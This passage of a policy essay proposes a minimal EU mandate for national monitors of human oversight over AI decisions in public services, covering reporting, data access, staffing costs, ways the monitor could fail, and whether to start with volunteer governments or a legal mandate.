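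Equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination, offer a closer match. Two directives of 2024 set standards for their independence and resources, and require them to report at least every four years on the state of equal treatment in their country. These reports, like an AI monitor's, concern a whole society. Member states had until June 2026 to apply the directives, so it is too early to judge the results. The EU first required equality bodies in 2000 but did not set proper standards for them until 2024. Fiscal councils also waited, from 2011 to 2024, for some of their safeguards. Governments are unlikely to welcome strict standards at the outset, but adding them once weak bodies exist seems even harder.

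### A minimum design

A first mandate could be small. It might cover the five public services in each country where AI systems handle the most decisions about individuals, and contain these parts:

- **One report a year.** By 30 June the monitor publishes how many decisions people made or changed, what share of planted errors staff caught, and whether each service could still work without its AI system.
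- **Data access.** Ministries must keep the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the time a person spent on it, and hand these over within 30 days. New contracts must oblige suppliers to provide the logs.
- **Comply or explain.** The responsible minister answers each recommendation in public by 31 August, in time for the draft budget on 15 October.
- **A funding floor.** The law guarantees enough money for a fixed amount of testing, whatever else the monitor does.
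- **Outside evaluation.** Every four years, reviewers from other countries repeat part of the testing and publish any errors they find.
- **A central board.** It compares methods, publishes results for all countries side by side and lends specialists to small states. It would resemble the European Fiscal Board but have its own budget.

Suppose two experienced caseworkers separately decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases from each service, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and each case takes 45 minutes. They need

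5 × 1,000 × 2 × 0.75 = 7,500 hours,

or about 4.7 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. With planted errors to prepare, contracts to read and a report to write, the monitor might need 11 people. At €90,000 each they would cost about €1 million a year, close to the budget of a typical fiscal council.

A monitor that samples 1,000 cases would miss small changes. If reviewers disagree with the AI in 12% of cases one year, the rate would have to reach about 15% the next before the monitor could be reasonably sure the rise was not due to chance. Most yearly reports would therefore contain little news, and the monitor should not present a one-point change as a trend.

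### How it could fail

A government could create a token body, as Germany arguably did with a fiscal secretariat of about one full-time employee. A duty to provide "adequate" resources is hard to enforce because it is unclear exactly when a government has broken it. A duty to decide 5,000 cases independently is much clearer. If the monitor has the staff for only 600, the shortfall is obvious and the Commission has a specific breach to take to court. The drawback is that a monitor may spend all its money on the tests the law lists and never look at a service the law doesn't cover, where something worse is happening.

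**Data from AI companies.** HIIG cites research by the AI Now Institute which found that companies typically commission and control the outside audits of their own systems. A monitor that relied on voluntary reports from developers would similarly depend on the companies it monitored. Starting with public services reduces this problem, because a ministry is a customer and can refuse to buy a system without usable logs. Refusing is harder if only one or two suppliers can do the job, and starting with public services leaves out AI in private companies.

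Market surveillance authorities have stronger powers to obtain company documents, and a monitor could ask them for help. It would then depend on how quickly and willingly they responded, as the rights bodies do under the amended Article 77. The monitor should at least be free to name any ministry or supplier that withheld data and to publish the question that the monitor could not answer.

To keep ministries from choosing their own critics, parliament could appoint the monitor's leaders for a single long term, preferably with some opposition votes. Requiring opposition votes can leave seats empty for years, as may have happened with Slovenia's fiscal council, so the law would need a fallback, such as letting the head of the audit office name temporary members after six months. A ministry could still weaken the monitor by lending it staff who expect to return, so the monitor should hire its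 own reviewers or borrow them from another country.

A monitor with 11 staff will be tempted to let an AI model read all the case files. Suppose a benefits ministry makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,400 are wrong. A checking model that catches 80% of the errors would report 8,320. If the model misses most of the same kinds of errors as the ministry's system, perhaps because one company built both, it might catch only 20% and report 2,080, and the ministry would seem to make far fewer errors than it does.

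If people judged 1,000 of the same cases, they should find about 104 errors. If the checking model flagged only 21 of those errors, the monitor would know not to trust it. AI could therefore help the monitor check more cases, provided that people still draw a random sample themselves and judge the cases in it.

This safeguard becomes less useful once AI systems decide benefit claims more accurately than caseworkers do, because many of the disagreements will then be the caseworkers' mistakes. The monitor could still check the hardest cases against later court rulings. It could also treat accuracy as a secondary issue and ask whether a minister who wanted different decisions could get them, and whether a claimant could persuade a person to look again, since a very accurate system can fail both tests.

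### Pioneers first or a mandate first

The main argument for starting with volunteer governments is that people know very little about how to measure human influence. When the EU wrote its fiscal mandate, a handful of countries had run budget watchdogs for years, but AI monitors have no comparable record. If the EU chose a poor indicator now, 27 countries would be collecting it and ministries would learn to game it. Two or three willing governments could try blind reviews and planted errors, find out which of these tests staff can easily game, and publish the results. They would also be more likely to give their monitor real data, since they had chosen to create it.

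Some voluntary bodies already exist outside the EU. Canada has a university-led observatory on the social effects of AI, and Brazil launched its own in 2024. Within the EU, Spain set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but in June 2026 it was still among the 12 states with incomplete arrangements.

The argument for a mandate is that the first countries to volunteer would probably be those with the least to hide, since a ministry that suspects its staff approve whatever an AI system recommends has every reason to avoid a test. Waiting also means permanently losing information. If a benefits office stops keeping records of human decisions in 2027, a monitor created in 2032 can't find out how things worked before, and the caseworkers who remembered may have left.

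But a mandate would be slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and five years later nine of 27 member states had both kinds of authority. At the same pace, a 2027 proposal for AI monitors would put them in a third of member states by 2032. Volunteers could run several rounds of tests in that time, but the wait might be too long if AI takes over public decisions quickly.

EU law could first require ministries to keep comparable records and let each country decide whether to create a monitor. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for a yearly report. The EU could extend this minimum to five years for public authorities and require them to also record the final decision and the time a person spent on it. This would create storage costs and privacy risks, but it would fit an existing law and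 be far easier to agree on than 27 new institutions. The first countries to create monitors could then work out how to use the records, and a later mandate could require monitors in the remaining states.
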